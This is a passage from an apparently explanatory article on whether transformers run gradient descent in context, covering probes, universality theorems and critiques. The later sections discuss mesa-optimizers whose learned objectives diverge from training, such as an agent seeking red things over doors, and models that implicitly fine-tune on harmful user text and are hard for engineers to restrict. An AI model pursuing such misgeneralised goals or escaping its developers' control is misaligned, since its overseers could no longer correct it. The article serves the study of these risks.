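Probes of trained transformers with seven softmax attention layers found much of this. The previous vector was readable after the first attention layer, and the corrected inputs and the next vector became easier to read in later layers. Models with three and seven layers also had nearly the same prediction error as three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm, respectively. The researchers had tuned those steps for accuracy, not to match the transformers.

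The first finding is the most specific, since any method that approaches least squares gradually would make the next vector more readable with depth, and Newton's method would also correct for curvature. The inner model is also linear in its trained weights, so no error signal crosses a hidden layer. For nonlinear sequences, the outer transformer's MLPs supply the features. The paper describes the learned algorithms as greedy and local, using only "bottom-up information", unlike backpropagation.

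*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves that softmax attention can take a gradient step for classification with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. On 512 prompts, a trained layer and the constructed step had similar losses, probabilities for the correct class and uncertainty. These measures depend only on the predictions, so they do not show which algorithm the trained layer uses.

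### If transformers can express almost anything

Recent universality results make it less surprising that transformers can express any particular algorithm. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that one fixed transformer can exactly reproduce every transformer of a given size by changing only its input embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. In the proof, the embedding holds the target transformer's weights, and the fixed layers select the ones needed at each step.

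The fixed layers can consist of zeros and ones. They can even be random, since a sufficiently wide random transformer has this property with probability 1. The proof covers softmax attention, residual connections and gated MLPs. If some transformer built from these parts runs backpropagation, a random one can too, given enough width and the right embedding.

*In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the target's weights in the prompt instead. Two fixed softmax attention layers can then imitate any single attention head, including one that takes a gradient step for a linear model. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* later extends this to a broad class of continuous functions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), a fixed transformer runs entire feed-forward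 networks described in the prompt but does not train them. The number of prompt tokens is at most the sum of the ranks of the weight matrices, or 120 for six 20 × 20 matrices.

These results suggest an objection. If transformers can express almost every algorithm, then weights for backpropagation would exist whether or not trained models use it, so a proof that they exist is hardly evidence that models do. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Learning that a construction exists multiplies the odds that a model uses the algorithm by:

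P(construction exists | model uses it) / P(construction exists | model does not use it)

The numerator is 1, so if the denominator is also close to 1, the odds barely change. If you had given a construction only a 50% chance of existing in the second case, the odds double, and a 10% belief that the model uses the algorithm rises to 18%.

The objection is convincing when a theorem sets no limit on size, as with the softmax theorem of Wu and colleagues, whose proof would work for almost any smooth algorithm. It has less force when there is an explicit bound, because it was not obvious in advance that the algorithm would fit into a transformer of that size. Universality itself can be extremely expensive. To imitate attention-only transformers with L layers, H > 1 heads of dimension d, and token vectors of D numbers, the construction of Liu and colleagues needs token vectors of width:

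2H(Hᴸ − 1)d/(H − 1) + HᴸD

For 2 heads, 3 layers, d = 28 and D = 30, this is 1,024. It is 23 trillion for 8 heads, 12 layers, d = 32 and D = 256, which is about the size of the transformers in many in-context learning experiments. They also prove that any universal transformer that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least H^(L/2), which is 262,144 in the second case. For comparison, Wu and colleagues' construction for a six-layer inner network with 20 neurons per layer needs 2,822 numbers per token.

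Universality also moves the algorithm from the weights to the prompt, where it must still be specified. In the prompts of Hu and colleagues, every token carries two copies of the target head's weights, one multiplied by the token's position. With d = D = 20, that is 2,400 numbers per token, whereas an ordinary prompt contains only the examples. In the 2025 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models already contain a library of algorithms and that prompts select among them, but the proof doesn't place any such library in the weights. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Hu, Liu and colleagues replace "libraries" with "interpreters", which fits the proof better because an interpreter doesn't contain the programs it runs.

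Experiments by Liu and colleagues also show that universality guarantees little about learning. They trained only the embedding and the output matrix of otherwise fixed transformers. One group of tasks involved finding earlier occurrences of a symbol and reading off what came next, sometimes several times in a row. With attention alone, accuracy was between 29% and 39%, compared with 20% for guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to difficult optimization, not to a lack of capacity.

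Residual connections and layer normalisation were important for making the models learn, raising accuracy to between 86% and 100%, but the universality proof fails with standard layer normalisation. An all-zero input stays zero when multiplied by any embedding, so the fixed transformer can produce only one output for it, whereas the target's output can be anything, depending on its trained normalisation parameters.

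The other reply to the objection is that training sometimes does find a construction. For one linear-attention layer, training recovered the constructed weights in experiments, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best weights implement one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Universality does not weaken this evidence, because a close match with one algorithm is harder to explain as a coincidence if the model could have learned many others.

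However, a single linear-attention layer can implement only a few kinds of prediction rule. Suppose the input coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and positive and negative values are equally likely for both the inputs and the weights that generate the labels. By symmetry, the layer's best prediction for a query x is c Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ for some c, and with c = η/n this is exactly the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights. Any successful training run therefore had to end up close to it. Deeper models can implement many more rules, so a match with gradient descent would be more informative, but the observed matches are less exact.

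### Mesa-optimizers

A trained model that runs gradient descent internally would be an example of a mesa-optimizer, a kind of model that AI safety researchers discussed before there was much evidence for it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. In the paper's terms, the ordinary training process is the base optimizer. If it produces a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is the mesa-objective.

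The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. By this definition, a hand-built transformer that runs backpropagation is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce it. The constructions can still show what a mesa-optimizer might look like.

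*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* calls its trained models mesa-optimizers. The term fits the models with several layers fairly well, because Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers that search through parameter settings. It is doubtful for single-layer models, because the layer computes a weighted sum of the labels and never compares two settings of w or computes the loss itself. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues present their trained transformers as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization and call for more work outside their controlled setting.

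Blaine, who runs the interest group AI Safety Tokyo, argues in the post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* that neither the 2022 paper nor the work of Dai and colleagues on GPT shows this in language models. One reason is that the tasks differ. When a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with Germany, the model has already learned Germany's capital in training, and the examples mainly indicate that the answer should be a capital. A regression prompt contains all the information about its task, and the researchers trained the transformers specifically on such prompts, whereas GPT learned to use examples without being trained for that purpose.

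The 2023 paper partly answers this. Its transformers were trained only to predict sequences, but when they received pairs of inputs and labels, their error on linear regression rose at first and then fell as the number of pairs grew. The error rises because the first layer joins every vector to the next one, so it also pairs each label with the following input, which produces 19 false pairs in a prompt with 20 examples. Language models show the same rise and fall, but the sequences in the paper are much simpler than text.

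Blaine also distrusts results that depend on linear attention, and notes that the softmax and deeper models in the 2022 paper never matched plain gradient descent exactly. The 2023 paper has some relevant evidence here too. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the inputs had enough dimensions, this hardly changed the loss, except when they replaced the first layer, which has to copy tokens.

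A further complaint is that GD++, the variant that did match the deeper models, has free parameters and looks invented for the purpose. A comment under *gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers* points out that it closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent. With S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and w* as the least-squares solution, the two updates are:

Gradient descent: w − w* ← (I − (η/n)S)(w − w*)

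GD++: x ← (I − γS)x

GD++ therefore multiplies the inputs by the same kind of matrix that gradient descent applies to the weight error. This makes it a natural algorithm for attention to learn, though the fitted parameters still make it easier to get a match.

Blaine's conclusion about language models is well supported. Blaine suggests that in-context learning and fine-tuning may change a model in similar ways simply because both improve its predictions, whereas the random changes used for comparison usually worsen them. The untrained controls and the layer-causality argument of Deutch and colleagues also support that conclusion.

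### Minimising a loss and pursuing a goal

Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-optimizers because the mesa-objective can differ from the objective used in training. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for red things instead, and in a maze with blue doors it would skilfully navigate to red things that aren't doors. They are particularly concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalise to the real world.

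In-context regression also has two objectives. Training rewards low error on the query, while the inner gradient steps reduce error on the examples. These can conflict, for instance when the labels are noisy and fitting them closely makes the prediction worse. This is ordinary overfitting and does not involve the model pursuing a goal in the world.

The inner loss depends on the prompt. In the earlier linear-regression example, two attention layers predict 4.5 for x = 3 from the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the same layers predict −4.5 if the labels are −2 and −4. The model has no lasting bias toward either function. Its search also covers only the inner weights. Easier examples from the user could lead to a low error, but the search does not include ways of getting them.

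A planner would have to represent possible actions, predict their results and choose an action by how much it values those results. None of the constructions or trained regression models described here does this. Gradient descent inside a language model would therefore be evidence that training can produce internal optimizers, but little evidence about whether those optimizers have dangerous goals. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

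### Inner training on harmful text

The risk could be different if the inner network were a language model, because the inner training would then change the text it produces. Panigrahi and colleagues, who designed TinT, a transformer that fine-tunes a smaller one, worry that a deployed model might train an inner model on whatever text users provide. Earlier constructions needed such large outer transformers that this seemed a minor concern, but TinT needs far fewer parameters. In the worst case they describe, a user supplies harmful text, the model implicitly fine-tunes on it, and the output becomes even more harmful.

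The TinT paper's impact statement makes two compatible claims, one about TinT and one about language models already in use. It states that TinT does not appear to make harmful behaviour more likely, because people could already fine-tune models in the ordinary way. It also states that existing language models can plausibly fine-tune a complex inner model, so their behaviour could change while they read a prompt, even though users can't edit their weights.

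The second claim goes beyond what the construction shows. TinT depends on features that ordinary language models lack, such as new inner weights supplied at every layer. Panigrahi and colleagues did not test it on harmful text, and they had not yet examined what biases a single gradient step might introduce.

Malicious text can influence any model that learns from its context, whatever the mechanism. Inner fine-tuning would matter if it spread that influence further, for example if harmful examples on one subject changed the answers on unrelated ones. But the changes to the inner weights would exist only in the activations, so a new conversation without the malicious text would start from the original inner weights.

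Panigrahi and colleagues also suggest that developers could pretrain models with built-in fine-tuning and have them learn to detect malicious content without a separate filter. But they warn that a model that updates itself internally is hard to restrict. Engineers could easily stop the inner training in TinT by setting its learning rate to zero, because that rate is part of the outer weights. If a model had learned such a mechanism, engineers would first have to find the mechanism.
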